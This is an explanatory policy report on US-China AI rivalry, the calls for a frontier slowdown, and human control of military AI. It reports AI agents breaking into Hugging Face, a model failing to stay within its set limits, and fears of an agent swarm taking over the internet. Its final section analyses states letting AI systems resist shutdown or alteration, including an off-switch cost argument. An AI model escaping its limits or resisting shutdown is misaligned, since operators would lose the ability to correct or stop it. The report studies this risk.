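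Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem across the industry, where no laboratory thinks it can slow down alone without falling behind. The US government could solve the American part of this problem by binding every American developer to the same rule, so that none is at a disadvantage to the others, but it cannot bind Chinese developers. Treating American competitors as if they were Chinese ones therefore makes a slowdown look harder than it is.

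Companies sometimes hold back unilaterally. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of another model, which did not reliably stay within the limits set for it. But OpenAI acted after a public accident had already damaged its reputation, and it might not have stopped in response to a warning alone.

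Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry with China. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation so that democracies have a "commanding lead" by 2028 and avoid a neck-and-neck race. A longer lead would leave more time for safety work and would also protect Anthropic's business from cheap Chinese models.

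### The calls to pace AI development

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Meta's chief scientist signed two weeks before Zuckerberg argued for acceleration.

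The signatories of an open letter from frontier lab employees wrote that each company, and each country, is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools to control the pace of automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, points out that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown but did not ask for one to begin. Press reports soon blurred this distinction, and *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) said that more than 1,000 researchers had endorsed a coordinated slowdown.

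Amodei did ask for one on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify.

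Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), evaluators will have desks, entry badges and company laptops, and may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, except for sensitive details. Amodei warned that some forms of the second step are legally difficult and need government support. This obstacle is unrelated to China and presumably arises because competition law restricts agreements between rival companies.

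He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, not to stop training them. He thought that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But he would slow down only as far as the American lead allows. Qubit reports that he would protect that lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China and acting against smuggling and unauthorised distillation. Anthropic had just accused people linked to Alibaba of using 151 million exchanges with its Claude models to copy the models' abilities.

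Amodei's change of mind is some of the best evidence on whether having a close rival rules out restraint. Earlier in 2026 he had called a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped. By September Chinese models were at least as close to American ones as before, so the competitive risk of slowing down had not fallen, but he had come to see AI as more dangerous. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a stronger swarm could take over the entire internet.

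In 2023, he had also opposed a pause for a reason unrelated to China. He argued that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and compared studying them to investigating human psychology with experiments on bacteria.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but is skeptical of the essay, noting that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in front benefits if everyone slows down together. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Sam Altman and Elon Musk also supported the proposal. But their companies may also have had something to gain, because a company that is behind benefits when the leader slows down.

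Some opponents would dislike the proposal even without the rivalry with China. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) mostly objects to government control. It argues that large companies can afford to follow complicated rules that would ruin a new competitor, and that foreign governments might use an international agreement to limit what AI systems may say to Americans. It also recalls that OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, for fear of misuse that now looks exaggerated.

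### Trump's refusal to brake

Trump answered Amodei the next day. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) also reports that he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning about "things that won't happen". House Speaker Mike Johnson was more open to limits. He wanted "some guardrails" to keep AI from getting out of control, provided that the United States kept its edge over China.

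Over the following weeks Trump rejected limits in several settings. In a speech at the United Nations he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China* (2026). Before meeting Xi Jinping on 24 September he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Two days later he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported. (He and Xi did agree to warn each other of serious AI incidents.)

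Trump argued both that slowing down would let China win and that the danger is not real. According to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, he told a conference by phone in September that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax". The second argument would justify his policy without the first. If Trump believes both, his refusal to slow down does not show that he would knowingly accept a high risk to beat China.

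On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". An audit of a company's safety work need not delay its models, so the accord let Trump respond to public alarm without slowing AI development. It also suited companies that prefer voluntary commitments to laws.

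In an interview for CBS's *60 Minutes*, broadcast on 8 November, Ross Douthat asked Trump whether the United States should accept the risks of AI in order to stay ahead of China. Trump did not name a level of risk he would accept, but said the risks were manageable. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, but he did not want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position", according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. When Douthat mentioned that some company heads see a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity, Trump said China would have the technology anyway and the danger was not as real as people claimed. He added that the Justice Department could handle it, as Lautier recounts.

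A few days after the Democrats won a sweeping victory in the midterm elections, Trump said that he would "absolutely" work with them on AI safety. His friendlier tone probably had more to do with the elections than with any news about China. Lautier is unimpressed, and says Trump tolerates only guardrails that nobody has written yet.

The new tone did not extend to international rules. Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, as Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports. Fear of falling behind China does not fully explain his opposition, because an enforceable agreement that bound both countries equally would not put the United States behind. Trump may doubt that anyone could enforce such an agreement on China. He may also dislike international bodies.

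### China's reply and its own rules

China's foreign ministry rejected Amodei's essay on 14 September. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of plans to contain China.

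Chinese officials objected mainly to the restrictions that Amodei attached to his proposal. Guo did not claim that America would win if China slowed down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute questions how the two countries could cooperate on safety while Washington denies China the most advanced chips. From Beijing's perspective, Amodei's plan would require China to help slow the race and accept second place. The Chinese government could refuse those terms even if it had no wish to race.

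Xi's own view of the competition is harder to establish. Trump said that Xi told him in Beijing in May that the two countries were "fighting for it" and the others were far behind (Guldogan, 2026, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China’s Xi*). This account is second-hand, and Trump likes the idea of a two-country race.

Trump has said repeatedly that China has no guardrails, which is false. China's government has regulated AI more heavily than the US government has:

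- Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". Services that could sway public opinion also need a security assessment.
- In March 2025 the government announced rules for labelling AI-generated content, which took effect that September.
- In July 2026 rules on humanlike AI services took effect. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were going to disable some custom agents because of them.

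Beijing has also built oversight of AI into its cybersecurity law, according to Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*. Chinese companies lose time and products to these rules. China adopted them even though it is months behind the United States and so has more reason to avoid them, which suggests that the rivalry does not rule out all restraint.

China's AI rules mostly guard against dangers the Communist Party has long feared. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security and ideological stability as well as critical infrastructure. The rules prohibit chatbots from criticising the Party, but may not require a company to tell anyone when it trains a far more capable model. Vesti.bg reports that China's leaders treat domestic regulation and the international race as separate matters, and do not want outsiders to limit development. The rules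 are much better evidence of what the government will give up to prevent a danger it takes seriously than of whether it would slow the development of its best models.

China has also softened its rules to promote economic growth. The first draft of the 2023 rules covered research and development as well as services offered to the public, and required companies to ensure that their training data was accurate. The final version exempted systems that the public cannot use and required companies only to improve the quality of their data. Competition with the United States may have contributed, but the government also wanted AI to revive a weak economy after the pandemic.

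### How much does the rivalry explain?

The US government often favors other interests when they conflict with staying ahead of China, which suggests that staying ahead is not its main aim.

| Decision | Does it help the US stay ahead? | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking Biden's order, January 2025 | Hardly, since sharing test results takes little time | A campaign promise, dislike of regulation |
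| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | A little, by reducing legal costs | Lobbying, objections to Colorado's law |
| Selling H200 chips to China, December 2025 | No, it gives Chinese developers more computing power | A share of the proceeds, exports |
| Barring Anthropic from government contracts, 2026 | No, it costs the government a leading supplier | A dispute with the company |
| Refusing to slow development, September 2026 | Probably, at least for a time | Belief that the danger is exaggerated |

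Trump has cited the ban on Anthropic as proof that America has guardrails. Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist* reports that he told Fox News, "We shut them down fast." A federal judge had already ruled the ban illegal. A government that thought everything depended on the next few months of AI progress would probably not boast of shutting out one of its two or three best developers.

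The timing also fits poorly with the idea that rivalry drove these decisions. Mint's *How America’s dizzying AI strategy plays into China’s hands* describes an administration that began by promoting chip exports and only about a year later warned that Chinese laboratories were catching up. By then it had already carried out much of its deregulation. As the alarm grew in 2026, Washington moved slightly towards oversight, with the accord in September and the talk of guardrails in November. The Hugging Face attack and the elections explain that shift better than anything that happened in China.

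Because of the rivalry, even politicians who want guardrails, such as Johnson, will not support a limit that might endanger the American lead, and Amodei accepts the same condition. They assume that a slowdown would threaten the lead, but this could be wrong. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a slowdown would shrink the lead less than most people expect. Still, the assumption is widespread enough to keep a rule that would delay AI development by months off the agenda, whatever Trump believes about the danger.

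Without China, Congress would probably still not have passed strict limits by the end of 2026, because the companies, their investors and many Republicans would have opposed them anyway. Their arguments would have been easier to answer, though. How much the rivalry matters may become clearer if Chinese models fall further behind, as some reports in November suggested they would. If the American lead grows to a year and the US government still refuses to use any of that time for safety, it will be hard to blame the refusal on China.

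## How has the rivalry affected human control of military AI?

Fear of faster enemy machines has made American military planners more willing to consider weapons that attack without human approval. As of early December 2026, however, the Pentagon's most recent public position was still that people made its decisions to strike, and its published rules on autonomous weapons dated from 2023. Chinese officers write about the same pressure for speed. China's government says it opposes some autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify.

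### Why speed counts against human approval

Suppose that two warships detect each other at the same moment. Each has a system that can identify a target, choose a weapon and fire within 5 seconds, but one navy also requires an officer to approve every shot, which takes another 20 seconds. The other ship's missile, flying at 300 metres a second, covers 6 kilometres while the officer is deciding. The argument against human approval then goes as follows:

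1. Approval takes about as long as it always did, while everything around it gets faster. When the other steps took ten minutes, the officer's 20 seconds were 3% of the total. Now they are 80%.
2. A side that keeps the approval step could lose its weapons before it fires them, if the enemy has dropped the step.
3. Each side knows that the other has made the same calculation, so it expects the other to drop human approval, at the latest when a crisis begins.
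4. Each side therefore has a reason to drop it first, or at least to build weapons that can work without it.

The third step depends on what each side believes about the other. A drone that waits for human permission to attack may differ from one that doesn't only in a software setting, so the two look the same from the outside. A country that requires its officers to approve attacks can't easily prove it, and its rival may still prepare to face drones that attack without approval.

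The number of incoming weapons, as well as their speed, can overwhelm human operators. If thirty drones arrive within a minute and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the officer can deal with only six of them.

Armed forces accepted this argument for close defence long before the AI race. The Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since 1980, can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, which worked largely automatically, mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

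The argument that human approval is too slow is much weaker for most attacks. A commander who chose a bridge as a target yesterday loses nothing by taking 20 seconds to confirm the order. People can also give approval in advance, such as by allowing a weapon to attack any tank in a certain valley for the next hour. A human still makes the decision, but it is cruder because nobody will look again if a bus drives into the valley.

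An army might want autonomous weapons even without the speed argument, because any enemy can jam a radio link.

### Three degrees of human control

People use "AI weapon" for systems that leave very different amounts of control to people.

| Kind of system | What the machine does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Finds possible targets and suggests a response | Chooses the target and orders the attack (in the loop) |
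| Action under human watch | Chooses the target and starts the attack | Watches and can stop it (on the loop) |
| Fully autonomous weapon | Chooses the target and carries out the attack | Switches the weapon on, and may have no way to intervene afterwards |

In practice the first two can be hard to tell apart from the third. An analyst who must approve a hundred suggested targets in an hour has 36 seconds for each, and may do little more than agree with the machine. Someone who supervises a system that fires within 5 seconds has at most 5 seconds to stop it.

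*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, separate from the drone or missile that does the killing. Governments still have no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so two countries can both promise to avoid such weapons and mean different things.

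### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop, though many people assume it does, and it doesn't define "appropriate". An officer might exercise judgment by approving every shot, or by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

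The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. That includes weapons an operator can override, so both of the last two rows in the table count. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve again before the weapon enters service, along with the under secretary responsible for acquisition. Among other things, the officials check that:

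- the weapon keeps to the time and area its operators intended, and otherwise breaks off or asks for instructions
- trained operators have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off
- tests show how it performs in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat it
- lawyers have reviewed it.

This senior review is not required for weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, or for supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks by targeting equipment such as missiles. The speed argument is strongest for these defensive systems. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, although software can attack and respond faster than any missile. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

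Michael Horowitz, whose surveys on killer robots appeared earlier, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision. "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," he told reporters, according to Breaking Defense (2023). It therefore restrains developers mostly by requiring time and effort for testing and review. Developers must also reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but the directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

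### The January strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy memo for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that the risks of not moving fast enough "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth was telling the department to tolerate more mistakes for the sake of speed, but he did not explain what he meant by alignment. He may have been deciding to accept AI systems that might not do what their users intend, which is how the statement sounds. But elsewhere in the memo he used "aligned" and "aligns" for plans and guidance that agree with one another, so he may have meant that offices should act before they have all agreed.

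The practical instructions are clearer. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in military hands within 30 days of their public release. A three-month test like the one in the opening case would not fit in that time unless the company gave the military early access. He also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law, and he listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying in a speech that month that such barriers "are now treated as operational risks". Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not law, so the board might in principle be able to waive parts of it too, though there is no public evidence that it has.

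The strategy also includes a project to develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The memo does not specify whether the agents would recommend attacks or start them.

Hegseth wrote a good deal about adversaries but never named China, and he described the United States as ahead. In most of the models above, a leader with a comfortable lead can take more care, but he concluded that the United States had to move even faster. Rivalry is probably part of the reason, but he also attacked bureaucracy, "utopian idealism" and diversity policies in the same document, and he might have wanted many of these changes without a competitor.

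### The dispute with Anthropic

The January memo also required officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic, whose models the military used on its classified networks, refused to allow the models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. After months of negotiation failed, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk in March, which shut it out of military contracts.

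The Pentagon and Anthropic both said they were preparing for America's rivals. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CBS News that the military had to be ready for what China was doing and would not promise a company in writing to limit how it defended the country. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February that he wanted AI to help democracies defeat their autocratic adversaries, and that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. But he did not think current models were reliable enough to decide whom to kill, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve them.

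So they disagreed more about how good the technology was and who should decide than about the rivals. If Amodei is right about its reliability, such weapons would be a poor answer to China, because a rival's progress makes autonomous weapons more valuable only if they are reliable.

The courts have split over the two designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. He found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design",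 according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

The judge's concerns would be just as serious in a war against a country with no AI, so the ruling provides little evidence about the effect of rivalry. Removing a company's limits eliminates an outside check that did not depend on the armed forces' own judgment, but a commander can still require human approval.

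### The April targeting doctrine

The clearest official link between rivals and autonomy in military AI comes from an unpublished new edition of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which sets the procedures for deciding what American forces fire at. The Pentagon approved it in April 2026, and Bloomberg News obtained the text and reported on it in June.

A new chapter on the future describes current systems as having a human in the loop who initiates actions, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", the second row of the table. The planners went further, writing that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

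That sentence states the speed argument and makes the enemy's progress an explicit reason for giving up human control. It is still only a forecast, since the chapter doesn't order anyone to buy or use such a system. The doctrine also warns about relying on AI output without human oversight, and says that relying exclusively on AI poses "serious moral and legal dilemmas". It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide any. Commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area, whatever tools they use.

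Asked about the changes, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This reply is consistent with the doctrine, because it describes the present and the disputed chapter is about the future. The reply also leaves the Pentagon free to decide which decisions are critical.

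A Joint Staff spokesperson said that the new edition came out of a process that lasted several years and drew on exercises and wargames. If so, the idea probably does not come from Hegseth alone. It may be a more lasting belief among professional planners that an election is less likely to change. But wargames are an uncertain basis for it, because their designers decide how the enemy behaves. If they assume that the enemy no longer requires human approval, the side that still does will tend to lose.

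### The June order and the missing update

On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he claimed that competitors were using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He named no country and gave no evidence. An American officer who believes the claim has already accepted the third step of the speed argument.

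Trump did not take the fourth step in the memorandum. He ordered faster adoption of AI, but he also required military systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. He kept commanders accountable for how their forces use AI. He also required that no company be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval, which addresses the kind of problem that the Anthropic dispute had raised.

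The memorandum also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance, which had forbidden using AI to remove people from decisions about nuclear weapons. A classified annex that Trump ordered for the new memorandum may contain a similar ban.

A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, warned Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if the new version sped up the fielding of weapons, shortened their testing or left commanders less room for judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions instead of replacing them completely. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how an obscure policy document had by then become central to a debate in Washington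 about whether the military had adequate limits on its use of AI.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new version seems to have appeared publicly by early December, so it is unclear what the Pentagon has changed, if anything. It may have missed the deadline, or finished a version without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. If a new text appears, the most important parts will be the list of weapons exempt from senior review and the rules for waiving that review, because changing either one could weaken the directive considerably even if the Pentagon keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

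### The Senate's rules

Congress has moved towards firmer rules. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting the annual defence bill, which would write the directive's main requirements into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), human operators would have to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons. The weapons would need fail-safes for manual control, and the military would have to record how the weapons chose targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

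The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The committee left out a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so AI could still help choose what the missiles would hit.

Democrats proposed most of this text, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. That is good evidence that politicians who want to stay ahead of China can also support human control, at least when the rules don't ban the weapons themselves. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy. The rules would bind the military only if the final law included them. Enforcing them would also take money, and the Pentagon has asked to cut funding by two-thirds for the office that would oversee much of the testing.

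### The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners aim to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and have the command working in a basic form by 1 October 2027. The command is still a proposal. Trump could create it under existing law, but the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need an act of Congress, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate committee's draft includes a similar command.

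Much of the plan's work is about unmanned equipment, although its name suggests a decision to remove people from combat. A person may still control every shot fired by a remotely piloted drone. The planners' approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. A military could have that goal even if it faced no AI rival.

Large numbers of drones could still reduce human control because there may be too few people to operate them. An armed force with 100,000 drones in the air needs 100,000 pilots if each drone has its own, but only 5,000 if each person supervises twenty. A country that tries to match a rival drone for drone may therefore move its people from in the loop to on the loop, even if no machine has to react within seconds.

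### China's "intelligentized" war

Chinese officers expect what they call *intelligentized* war, in which AI is used throughout command, weapons and supply. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, and in October 2022 Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces.

In 2017, Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese armed forces, described how some Chinese military writers expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which people could no longer keep up with decisions made by machines. American planners can cite such articles as proof that China will drop human approval, and Chinese planners can now cite the American targeting doctrine in the same way.

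Other Chinese experts are more cautious. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that Chinese defence journals contained many worries about poor data, unreliable systems and accidental escalation. Officers who share these doubts have a reason to hold back even if they think the United States is ahead.

China's domestic politics could strengthen or weaken human control of military AI. The Communist Party insists on absolute control of the armed forces, which is hard to reconcile with autonomous weapons. But the Party has complained for years that some officers cannot assess a situation or make a decision, two of the failings it calls the "five incapables". Leaders who distrust their officers may be tempted to rely on machines, regardless of what the United States does.

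China is acquiring uncrewed military hardware. At a parade in September 2025, it displayed drones designed to fly alongside fighter aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and armed ground robots. Spectators could not tell how much any of them could do without an operator. In 2019, US Defense Secretary Mark Esper said that Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. Such advertisements are weak evidence of what the drones can do, and even weaker evidence of how the Chinese army would use them.

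Some of the research is meant to help commanders make decisions. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used DeepSeek's technology in a planning system. They claimed it assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for a conventional team of planners. An American commander who believed this might feel strong pressure to speed up, but a person could still choose among the plans.

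In international talks China has proposed banning some autonomous weapons. A paper it submitted to the United Nations talks in Geneva in 2022 gave five features of an "unacceptable" one:

1. It is lethal.
2. No person intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills indiscriminately.
5. It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

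The definition is usually read as covering only weapons that have all five characteristics. A drone that chooses and kills its own targets would be acceptable if its operators could recall it. Few armies would want a weapon that nobody could stop and that killed at random, so China could accept a ban based on this definition and give up almost no military capability.

The American definition is much broader, so the same drone would count as autonomous under Directive 3000.09. It would normally need the senior review, but it could pass. Neither government's position therefore rules out a weapon that selects and attacks people by itself, as long as someone can switch it off. China has published no counterpart to the directive, so outsiders don't know what tests or approvals a Chinese weapon must pass. Trump's claim that competitors lack oversight could be true of China, but there is too little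 public information to show it.

### Doctrine, procurement and use

The effect of the rivalry is clear in military doctrine. American planners cite the enemy's progress as a reason to consider full autonomy, and some Chinese writers expect machines to outpace human judgment. Doctrine is the easiest kind of evidence to find but the least conclusive, because planners can describe a fully autonomous army that nobody ever builds.

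Procurement is better evidence, since it involves money and deadlines. The US Army wants to field autonomous artillery and combat vehicles, among other systems, by the 2028 financial year. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the planners of the new command want to use competitions, exercises and combat to choose which systems the military buys in quantity. A weapon that waits for human approval will tend to lose if the judges mainly reward speed, but it could win if they also penalise hits on the wrong target.

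Approval rules are changing too. In a memo on defences against drones signed on 28 September, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need, and an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. These requirements make restraint harder to defend inside the department. But the memo doesn't change the rules for using the weapons, and shooting down drones is one of the tasks where people are most likely to be too slow. Many enemies can also afford small drones, so the threat extends well beyond China.

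Evidence is scarcest on how the two militaries use AI in combat. American forces used Anthropic's models in operations against Iran, and the Pentagon's statement implies that people made every decision to strike. Nobody outside the government can check this without records of how the military chose its targets. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its AI has no comparable combat record. The most important change could also be the hardest to detect, because a drone that waited for human approval in every test could have that requirement switched off for its first wartime mission.

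## Why might a state let its AI systems protect themselves?

A state might let an AI system protect itself because an enemy could otherwise shut it down. Armed forces and computer networks already rely on limited forms of self-protection, and in 2023 the Pentagon made one of these forms easier to develop. But there is little public evidence that the United States or China has deliberately permitted a general AI system to resist shutdown, and the published American rules require AI systems to allow it.

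### When an enemy can reach the off switch

Suppose a navy has a fleet of uncrewed patrol boats and can order any of them to stop. The order is useful when a boat malfunctions, but an enemy that learned to forge it could halt the whole fleet on the first day of a war. The enemy could also send the boats home with a forged recall order, or install its own software with a forged update.

Spies have already used an update in this way. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update that the American company SolarWinds sent to its customers. Up to 18,000 organisations, including several US government departments, installed the update because it came through a channel they trusted.

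Whether the navy should keep its off switch depends partly on how often the navy and its adversary would each use it. Suppose a boat malfunctions dangerously on 2% of missions, and being unable to stop it would do 50 points of harm on an invented scale. A forged order to stop would do 10 points of harm, because the mission would fail. Removing the switch then does an average of 1 point of harm per mission, and keeping it does 10 points multiplied by the chance of a forgery. Removal looks better if the navy puts that chance above 10%.

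If officials believe the chance is 15% when it is really 1%, they accept a loss of 1 point to avoid a loss of 0.1. Exaggerated fear of the rival can therefore make an off switch seem more dangerous than it is. The navy could also keep the switch and make the order harder to forge.

Removing the switch would not end the enemy's influence either, since an enemy can deceive a machine without giving it orders. Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate today's leading AI systems. If an enemy tricked a patrol boat into attacking a ferry, the patrol boat's owner would badly need to stop the attack.

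### Four kinds of self-protection

People use "self-protection" for abilities that carry very different risks.

| Kind | Example | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Defence against attack or capture | A gun on an uncrewed ship shoots down a drone | The technology exists, and American rules provide for it |
| Carrying on without communications | A drone finishes its route after losing its radio link | Yes, and it is common in simple forms |
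| Automated cyber defence | Software isolates an infected computer | Yes for blocking attacks, but little is public about striking back |
| Resistance to shutdown or alteration | An AI system refuses an order to switch off | Mostly a subject of theory, with little public evidence of state policy |

The last row is the only case in which a state knowingly gives a machine some protection against its own operators. The other cases can have the same effect by accident. For example, a boat that ignores its radio to avoid forged orders also ignores real ones.

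### Defending a drone or a ship

On 15 December 2016, a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater glider in the South China Sea. According to Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*, the survey ship USNS Bowditch was trying to recover two gliders in international waters, about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. The Chinese ship launched a small boat and picked up one of them. *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Incident* describes the glider as an unclassified instrument that measured salinity, temperature and the speed of sound in water. China claimed that the glider had been spying on Chinese operations, according to Naval Today's *China returns seized US Navy underwater glider*.

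China returned the glider four days later, after what it called "friendly" talks, according to NPR (2016). Cook (2016), in *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Return*, called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel", meaning that other states have no right to seize it. That legal status was the glider's only protection and did not prevent the seizure, but the United States recovered it through diplomacy within a week.

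A state that wanted more protection could build a vessel that dives, flees, erases its data or shoots. Shooting would have meant firing at Chinese sailors to save an unclassified instrument. Stronger protection is easier to justify in wartime, when an enemy will not return what it captures, and for a vessel whose AI software the enemy could copy and study.

Crewed warships already have automatic defences, such as the Phalanx gun. The Aegis combat system on US Navy ships has modes with varying levels of autonomy. These weapons protect sailors as well as equipment, and someone aboard can shut them down. An uncrewed ship has no sailors to protect and no one aboard who could shut such weapons down.

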